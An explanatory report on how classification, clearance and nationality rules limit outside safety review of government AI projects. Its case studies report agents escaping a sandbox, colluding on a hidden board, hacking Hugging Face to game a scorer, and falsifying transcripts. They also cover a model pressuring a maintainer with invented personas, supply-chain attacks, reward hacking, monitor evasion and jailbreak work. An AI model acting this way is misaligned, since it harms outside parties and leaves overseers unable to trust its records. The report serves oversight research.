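# Secrecy and Classification as Obstacles to Outside Safety Review of State AI Projects

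## What outside safety review is and what classification restricts

Outside safety review is the examination of an AI system, or of its safety case, by people who neither build the system nor answer to those who do. A safety case is the developer's argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Governments are now bringing frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, into classified work. Classification is the legal marking of information so that only authorized people may see it. It is meant to keep secrets from spies and rivals, but it also excludes university scientists who could raise useful objections, unless an official gives them access.

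In a state AI project, meaning frontier AI work that a government runs, funds, directs or classifies, an outside reviewer's independence is a matter of degree. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, is an outsider to a private company such as OpenAI, but would be much less independent of a laboratory under the same president. A legislature or a foreign institute would be more independent of that laboratory than CAISI.

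### Five jobs for outsiders

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. It proceeds largely by trial and error, so a red-teamer needs to use the model itself many times and read everything it returns. It also helps to know what surrounds the model. A chatbot can give bad advice, but the same model connected to an email system or a targeting database poses a different problem, and a red-teamer who does not know about the connection will not think to attack it.

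An independent evaluator estimates what a model can do and how often it does something dangerous, then compares the results with the developer's claims. The evaluator needs access to the version people will use, the developer's test methods and results, and preferably internal records such as the model's written reasoning. Final answers alone can be misleading, since a model may behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

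In scientific peer review, specialists check claims by reading the method and evidence, looking for mistakes and, if the matter is important enough, repeating the work. They need the paper, the data and often the code. Peer review also needs many readers, because a referee can miss an error that another reader finds years after publication.

People tend to forget the job of receiving warnings until something goes wrong. An employee who believes that managers are ignoring a danger needs someone to tell, perhaps an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), a congressional committee or a journalist. The recipient needs particulars such as test logs and messages, enough technical help to judge them, and a legal right to receive them. Without that right, giving the warning may itself be an offense.

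Oversight by legislatures and auditors rarely involves direct access to the model. A committee or audit office needs to know that a project exists, what it costs, what has gone wrong and whether officials followed their own rules, and it needs the power to demand documents. Legislators can cut off a project's funding, which red-teamers cannot do, but without independent evaluations from other reviewers they have only the project's own account.

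### How American classification works

Presidents, rather than Congress, have set most classification rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) traces the practice to an order Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1940. The present order is Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed on December 29, 2009 (text in the White House's *21st Century Government*). It was still in force in August 2025, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The federal nuclear secrecy rules, in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), still cited it in the version current to July 9, 2026. Earlier presidents often replaced their predecessors' orders, so a future president could probably write special rules for AI without waiting for Congress.

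An official may classify information under the order only if four conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information belongs to a listed category.
- The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause.

The categories of information that can be classified include weapons systems, cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. Most information about a military AI model fits at least one of these categories.

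Information is classified as Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave." Officials with significant doubt about which level applies must choose the lower one, and they must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether it needs to be classified.

Most classified documents, however, are classified because they reuse material that is already classified. Anyone who summarizes or restates such material must carry its markings over to the new document. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. An evaluator's report based on classified test results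 is therefore normally classified too. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that meets the standard for classification. A catalogue of a model's weaknesses would be an obvious candidate.

#### Clearance, need-to-know and secure rooms

A person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need-to-know to see classified information. A clearance is the government's finding that it may trust the person with information up to a given level. The White House text defines need-to-know as a determination within the executive branch that the person requires specific information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function."

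Under that definition, a scientist has a need-to-know only if someone in the executive branch first decides that the review is government business. Expertise or concern is not enough. Agencies must also establish the need before they begin clearance procedures, so a reviewer cannot get a clearance first and then look for a project to review. Agencies may waive need-to-know for historians and certain former officials, but the order has no matching waiver for safety reviewers. It does let an agency head disclose classified information to uncleared people in an emergency, when there is an imminent threat to life or the defense of the homeland requires it. This exception might cover a model that is about to do serious harm, but it would be hard to apply to the slower work of finding out whether a model could do such harm.

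Classification also restricts where people can read information. Nobody may take classified information off official premises without authorization. People read the most sensitive material in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a secure room built to resist eavesdropping, and leave their phones outside.

#### Special access programs

Special access programs have tighter controls than their classification level requires. Unless the president authorizes otherwise, only the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, the secretaries of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy, or their principal deputies can create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access will not protect it. The number of people with access must be reasonably small. Managers may also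 divide a secret program into compartments, so that staff in one may not see the work of another.

The limits apply to auditors as well. The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives body that supervises the classification system, inspects agencies on the president's behalf. But an agency head may restrict the office's access to a special access program to its director and one other employee, or in extraordinarily sensitive cases to the director alone. The director's job is to check how agencies handle secrets, and it does not require any knowledge of machine learning.

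#### What officials may not classify

The order bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to hold back information that needs no protection. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security."

On paper, these rules are generous to outside review, but the ban on hiding error depends on the official's motive, and the research rule depends on what counts as clearly related to national security. Suppose a military model deceives its operators during a test. The result is embarrassing, but it also reveals a vulnerability in a national security system, which officials may lawfully classify. An official who cites the vulnerability has a legitimate ground for classifying the result, whatever other motives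 the official may have. The same argument can be made for classifying research on how to control AI models once a military or intelligence agency relies on those models.

The order encourages people with authorized access to challenge a marking, forbids retribution against them and lets them appeal to an interagency panel. Someone who has never seen the document can complain to the Information Security Oversight Office or request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but has to guess at what is there. The office also conducts few inspections. In fiscal year 2024, it carried out five on-site inspections and examined nine classification guides, the manuals that staff follow when they mark documents. Eight of the guides were deficient in some respect. Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg made a similar complaint about the Pentagon in a memo of October 5, 2026, quoted in ExecutiveGov's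 *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, which blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications."

The intelligence committee of either chamber of Congress can vote to disclose classified information. The president then has five days to object, and the full chamber may have to decide. The Congressional Research Service found only one apparent use of this procedure by the House, in 2018, when the president declassified the document before any vote by the full House.

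The executive branch can also restrict what information reaches Congress. Truthout's *Trump Order Aims to Restrict What Federal Contractors Can Tell Congress* reports that, after the November 2026 elections, President Trump signed an order requiring federal contractors to notify the White House before they share information with Congress and to withhold whatever the administration deems confidential. Contractors who disobey risk losing their contracts. The order covers unclassified information, and it applies to AI companies that sell to the government because they are federal contractors. It may not survive a legal challenge where Congress has issued a subpoena.

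### Restricted Data, the nuclear exception

Nuclear secrets fall under a separate system, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act covers "Restricted Data," which means all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the material that can fuel a weapon or reactor), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. Ordinary national security information becomes secret when an official classifies it, whereas under the Energy Department's interpretation, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has seen it and the government had no part in producing it. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) calls this interpretation "born classified."

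New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on it. When private persons in the United States generate such information without a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing whether it is Restricted Data, and neither may delegate the task, according to the eCFR. The government can also remove information from the category, as it did with information on civil power reactors, largely because it wanted a commercial nuclear industry.

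Ordinary and nuclear classification have much the same levels, clearances and need-to-know rule, but they differ in who has to act first. AI research as such is not "born classified", so an official must decide to classify it and be able to describe the damage disclosure would cause. If a law treated AI research like nuclear research, researchers would need a ruling before they could speak. On a plain reading of the definition of Restricted Data, a red-teamer who asks a model to help design a nuclear weapon and gets a good answer may already have produced some.

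### The range of state AI projects

Classification restricts outside review least when a company builds and owns the model and the government tests it in secret. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes one such arrangement, the classified benchmarking of cyber capability under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The government can classify its own tests and findings, but the company can still invite red-teamers, publish research and sell access to the public. Outsiders can therefore form their own judgment of the model, although they cannot check the government's.

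A company's model is harder for outsiders to examine when it runs on a classified network. In May 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov. Outsiders may be able to test a related public model, but they ordinarily cannot see how the department has adapted the classified version, which data and tools it can access, or what it has done recently. The more the two versions differ, the less outsiders can learn about the classified one by testing the public one. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 presidential memo called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers against foreign adversaries.

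The most extreme case is a government-run laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the United States, only proposals for such a laboratory are publicly known. Everything it made would be produced by or for the government, so officials could consider classifying its code, training methods, failures and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). There might be no public version to test. All five kinds of outsider would then depend on official permission for nearly everything they saw.

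### Restrictions and the jobs they affect

Classified computers are also commonly kept behind an air gap, meaning that their network is physically separated from the internet. Air gaps can also be part of the higher security levels that specialists propose for model weights. Nondisclosure agreements can require signers to submit their writings for review before publication. Under the order, people who disclose secrets face reprimand, suspension without pay, removal or loss of access, and Congress has added criminal penalties for some disclosures.

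| Restriction | Jobs it affects most | Effect on the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | All five | Experts without a clearance cannot see the secret material, whatever their skill |
| Compartments | Independent evaluation, peer review, legislative and audit oversight | Even cleared reviewers see only part of the system |
| Air gap | Red-teaming, independent evaluation | Testers must work on site, often without their usual tools |
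| Publication bans | Peer review, independent evaluation | Other scientists cannot repeat or correct the work |
| Penalties for disclosure | Receiving warnings, legislative and audit oversight | Staff may stay silent, or speak only to authorized recipients |

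## What outside reviewers of AI models have found

How much is lost through these restrictions depends on what outside reviewers find when they have access. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from private companies that invited reviewers and set the terms, so it is only a rough guide to what a secret state project would lose by excluding them. In several cases outside review added little, and in some it did harm.

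### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. The models worked as agents, running commands and pursuing a task over many steps without a person directing them. Some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20.

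OpenAI then let in three investigators, two from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent organization that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another independent research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions with the models' unedited written reasoning, and to more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied computing credits worth about $400,000. The investigators could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had cut off its own researchers' access to the model too.

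The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test, but they wrongly expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. Most attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how to fool that scorer. The investigators had an AI model classify 100 of the agents by main motive. It labeled about 60 as trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check those labels closely.

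Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The false records are probably the review's most important finding, because people who supervise AI agents usually rely on records of what the agents did.

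#### What OpenAI already knew

OpenAI knew about the message board long before METR arrived. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents using one in May, and on June 27 staff traced a security alert to agents doing the same during a hacking test but decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July, incident-response leaders still did not understand the board's significance. OpenAI disclosed the board at a security conference on August 5, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts, three weeks before the investigators published.

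The outside investigators mostly helped explain the incident. Cotra says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the public accounts had left her with a "fundamentally incorrect conception" of it, in which a few agents were stealing answers. She and her colleagues discovered the efforts to falsify transcripts on their second-to-last day. OpenAI researchers had told them that the company's own scans for severe deception had found nothing notable so far. Those scans were still under way and might have found the false records later.

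The investigators also checked whether they had seen enough evidence to judge. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity, and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some overlapping with the earlier set. The investigators found the false records in the new material. In a classified program, a reviewer whose need-to-know covered only the first set might have been unable to get the rest.

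#### How independent the review was

OpenAI limited the review to seven questions and to events between June 26 and July 13. The investigators could not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

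Some readers on the forum LessWrong, in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to calling such a review independent, since METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting reviewers, and this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The critics are right that OpenAI held the power. Still, the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, and the company twice invited the investigators back after they complained of gaps in the data.

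Another objection is that the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and was often biased toward the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI says the review informed its own analysis. It has since promised tighter network controls, more monitoring of models' reasoning and a centralized process for handling incidents. The investigators' influence on these promises is unclear because their remit did not include remedies. METR wants such investigations to become routine, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

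### UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in the same month. While comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking ability, it ran one challenge 122 times across seven models. Its staff left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the models' full ability.

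UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said it had never seen a model show autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

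Anthropic seems to have learned of this behavior from UK AISI. In a post about other incidents, Anthropic said it still planned to assess the UK transcripts. The general danger was less surprising, since OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week before UK AISI noticed anything wrong.

The test also exposed members of the public to an attack. UK AISI admits that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that some of its instructions wrongly led agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution. Nobody was watching the runs live. The security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped everything within about an hour. UK AISI then told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. UK AISI has also begun to restrict internet access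 and introduce live monitoring.

UK AISI later found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) put the rate at 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers used a pre-release version and switched off its hacking filters. Astra sometimes exceeded the limits of the task even when the testers spelled them out, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

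By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes Astra as less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, based on OpenAI's own tests. Both results can be right, because UK AISI measured one kind of misconduct and OpenAI summarized many. But someone who had only OpenAI's summary would have expected an improvement where UK AISI found a rate more than four times as high.

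OpenAI probably knew the gist of UK AISI's findings before UK AISI published them. Gooding's article about the release, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, already mentions such violations. The findings did not stop the release, and UK AISI published its account on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks.

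### Unreliable scores and security flaws

Outside testers have also found that some measurements of AI models are less reliable than they appear. A model can get a passing score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR caught models doing this by reading their written reasoning, and concluded that the models recognized that users didn't want them to cheat. By July 2026, AISI had found cheating in every one of its tests of computer hacking ability.

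METR ran into the problem again in June 2026, when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was higher if METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated as successes rather than failures. A legislator who received only the final number from a secret laboratory would not know how its staff had counted such attempts.

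Government testers have found flaws that developers could simply repair. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI's engineers had fixed them within one business day. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to defeat the safeguards of the best-defended models. In July, it described its efforts to break the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models, and the problems that remain unsolved.

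### Hazards that developers found themselves

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports its own finding that Astra meets the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI also reported a weakness in its own safeguards, finding that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, at least when testers instructed them to try.

Developers can also watch a model for far longer than an outside tester can. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it let staff use its model Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behavior appeared only later, in monitored use inside the company. An outside tester with a few days' access before release would probably have missed it too. Developers can also review models on a larger scale.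 When Anthropic searched its records for incidents in which models had reached the internet by mistake, it had its model Claude review 9.2 million transcripts.

Some outside checks only confirm what the developer has said. OpenAI had already found that Astra was much more capable than its predecessor when Irregular, a contractor that tests models for hacking ability, reported its results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model an average success rate of 59% on one set of long tasks, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This second opinion is useful to anyone who distrusts OpenAI, but it gave OpenAI no new reason to act. A joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading American models in hacking, which may have reassured officials but also exposed no flaw that a developer could fix.

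Still, it is not enough for a developer to notice a hazard. OpenAI's staff had the relevant evidence on June 27 and let the test continue. An outsider with the same alert might have made the same decision. METR's investigation provides no evidence against this, because it did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident.

### Accidents in outside testing

UK AISI intended its models to have internet access, but OpenAI says that Irregular meant to run its tests offline and that a mistake in the setup let OpenAI's models onto the public internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models in outside tests sometimes compromised other people's systems.

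Claude models breached three real organizations during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic traced four incidents to tests built by a single outside partner, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when it was online.

These accidents give an official who runs a secret project a respectable reason to refuse outside testers. Each additional tester creates another chance for someone to connect the wrong cable or leave a filter off. But the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own tests, so keeping the work in-house does not remove the danger. OpenAI has promised to give its outside testers recommended security controls, which seems better than doing without outside testers.

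### Which findings needed deep access

Outsiders can learn some things about a model just by talking to it. AISI has tested whether chatbots disclose that they are AI when users ask, and whether the wording of a question makes a model more likely to flatter the user. Anyone with an account could try to repeat this work. Outsiders can study Kimi K3 even more closely because its developer has released the weights.

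The more alarming findings required much more access. An ordinary user could not have discovered what the agents did to Hugging Face, because OpenAI never released the research model and the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol has filters that the investigators think would probably have blocked many of the actions. The investigators could have established from the agents' messages alone that the agents were cooperating, but they needed the written reasoning to judge why individual agents joined in and whether they recognized that they were breaking the rules. They needed nearly complete transcripts to find the false records.

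UK AISI's staff needed versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without the usual filters, and for Astra they needed one before release, but they did not need to know how the companies had trained them. They also needed to record everything the agents did. A tester who saw only the final answers in July would have learned whether the agents solved the challenge, but not that one had tried to deceive a stranger.

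## How clearance and nationality rules reduce the number of reviewers

Many of the people who do this kind of testing could not do it on a classified American model. UK AISI's staff work for a foreign government, and many researchers at American companies and universities are not US citizens. Citizens must agree to secrecy, wait for and pass a background investigation, and then find an official willing to admit them to the specific program.

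The AI safety field is fairly small to begin with. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and similar companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, according to LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the US government could bring in AI specialists during a crisis. Universities and nonprofit groups employ more, but nobody keeps a complete list. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had slightly over 20 staff at the time. It is also unclear how many AI specialists already hold clearances, and LawAI learned from its interviews that even the government has no comprehensive database of them.

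### Citizenship

Only US citizens can obtain the clearances that classified AI work often requires, and LawAI notes that most AI specialists with doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the country were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That estimate includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share of foreign nationals must be lower, perhaps much lower.

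China is the largest source of foreign-trained elite researchers. The think tank MacroPolo, cited by Just Security, found that 38% of researchers publishing at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Researchers who are still Chinese nationals are probably the least likely to get access under any American rule.

Nationality can also matter when nothing is classified. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An article in Just Security argues that a model's answers can sometimes count as controlled technology. A foreign tester who checks whether an unreleased model will help with a chemical weapon might therefore receive an illegal export if the model does help. The government's policy is to deny Chinese nationals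 licenses for military technical data, so companies would probably have to exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons-related tests.

### Willingness to accept secrecy

Some qualified citizens will not want to be reviewers, because seeing the most sensitive material can bring a lifelong duty to submit related writings for government review. An academic who reads one classified report on deception by AI models might have to send later papers on deception to a government office before publishing them. A scientist who hopes to warn the public has a further reason to refuse, since someone who has never seen the secret material can speak more freely.

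Rules on financial conflicts of interest deter other experts. An outside expert hired by an agency becomes a federal employee, and federal criminal law forbids employees to work on matters that directly affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. Many AI researchers own shares or stock options in AI companies. An agency can appoint an expert as a "special government employee", who may serve up to 130 days a year and keep an outside salary, but the ban still applies.

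Former government employees also may not represent anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part. LawAI reports that lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read this rule, perhaps too cautiously, as barring staff from working on the same matter after they return to the university. Under that reading, a professor who studies AI deception could give up a lot by spending a few weeks on a secret review.

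### Investigation and denial

A Secret clearance typically takes several months, by LawAI's estimate, and a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information can take six months to over a year. AI companies release models much faster than that. Anthropic gave selected partners its model Mythos in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. A reviewer who applied for a Top Secret clearance when the first model appeared might still have been waiting when the third came out.

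Some applicants fail to get a clearance. The government's guidelines weigh foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, among other things. A naturalized citizen with close family in China meets the citizenship requirement but may have trouble with these guidelines. Past drug use can also disqualify people, and LawAI singles out Silicon Valley as a place where this could matter. Denial rates would understate the loss of reviewers, because people who expect a refusal may never apply.

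These grounds have little to do with whether someone can find flaws in an AI model. They may still be sensible, since a skilled reviewer who passes secrets to a foreign government could do serious harm.

### Admission to the program

A reviewer with a clearance must also have a need to know the information, and the officials who decide whether that need exists may be the same people whose work the reviewer would criticize.

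The reviewer also needs a legal arrangement for working with the agency. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits but not from for-profit companies. Agencies can appoint people from companies as expert consultants, but consultants may not do work that regular employees already do. This could be a problem for a safety reviewer, who may need to repeat the project's own tests. Schedule A appointments involve fewer formalities, but one of the most useful Schedule A provisions allows only 60 days' work a year. LawAI found that even these expedited routes routinely take three to six months. Contractors can sometimes start sooner if the agency has made the agreement in advance.

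### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people are qualified to review a secret model. Half are citizens, which leaves 100. Half of those accept the secrecy rules, which leaves 50. A fifth of those get clearance and admission in time, which leaves 10.

Suppose also that each reviewer has the same probability *p* of finding a particular flaw, and that they work independently. The probability that all *n* reviewers miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

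Reviewers may also share a blind spot. If *b* is the probability that the flaw is of a kind nobody in the group would notice, the probability of finding it is (1 − *b*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]. The last column of the table assumes that *b* is 0.2 for the cleared group.

| Chance that one reviewer finds the flaw | 200 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 10 reviewers with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.6% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
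| 5% | Over 99.9% | 40.1% | 32.1% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 79.9% |

Losing 190 reviewers hardly changes the chance of finding an obvious flaw. But if each reviewer has only a 5% chance of finding a flaw, the loss cuts the chance that anyone finds it from near certainty to about 40%. A project's own staff are also most likely to have missed subtle flaws like this, so outside review is most useful for finding them.

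The formula favors the large group because it assumes that reviewers work independently. Two hundred people rarely do, and many would try the same attacks. A secret project also could not easily give 200 people the logs and staff time that a thorough review needs, so each might be less likely to succeed than a member of a group of ten.

Selecting reviewers for clearance could make them more likely to miss the same dangers. It excludes most people who trained abroad and are not citizens, people who dislike secrecy, and people with unconventional lives. Those who remain are more likely to have worked for the same agencies and contractors, and to have learned about the system from the same briefings. Selection could also reduce this problem in some cases, because a person who knows how foreign spies attack military systems may notice a danger that a university scientist would not. Nobody seems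 to have measured which effect is larger for AI.

### The June 2026 directive

Nationality rules can suddenly bar reviewers from a model, even one on public sale. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person, including those in the United States. This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

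The Commerce Department acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. The department's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later tested weaker models and said they could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 150 security experts also signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end, as NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* reports.

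Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all of them, including Americans. On June 26, the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of American companies and federal agencies, numbering over 100 according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the license requirement on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that the company was still negotiating with the government at that point over its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

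#### Who lost access

The directive expressly covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but exempted green-card holders, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. That exemption would have spared some of the company's best-known immigrant researchers. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, reported that someone had proposed a broader rule for the June executive order, which would have banned foreign nationals from working on such models, though the idea never reached a draft.

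The directive also affected outside evaluators. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. A few days before the directive, the head of AISI's red team announced "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", according to The Stack. A universal jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, which would be much worse than what Amazon had found. As written, the directive excluded AISI's British staff just as they were making progress on the kind of weakness that worried the American government.

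It is unclear how much testing AISI lost. It had access to Mythos 5 by July, when it ran its hacking tests. CAISI had tested both Fable's original safeguards and their replacements by June 30, so American government evaluators did at least some work during the dispute.

The European Union was offered access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) from Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute. Chatham House argues that restricting access for foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. The American government could reply that the model might leak from any additional institute with access.

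#### The dispute over British access in September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to AISI beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had access. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy had exceptions or it only delayed British testing.

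The White House restored UK access to new AI models after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In October, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

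### Ways to admit more reviewers

Delay is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. LawAI recommends that agencies accept one another's clearances and grant more interim clearances, which give people temporary access during an investigation. It also suggests waivers or shorter look-back periods for past drug use when an expert is important and poses little risk. Its most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps of AI specialists whom the government would clear in advance and call up in a crisis. The government could use the same list for routine safety reviews. JASON, a group of cleared academics who advise the government, shows that some independent scientists will accept the terms of a clearance.

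In the illustrative calculation, each reviewer has a 5% chance of finding the flaw. Clearing all 50 willing citizens in time would raise the chance that at least one of them finds it from about 40% to 92%, without changing the citizenship rule. The government could also make more use of federally funded research centers such as RAND and MITRE, which already have cleared staff. But these centers depend on government money, so their reviewers would be less independent than university scientists.

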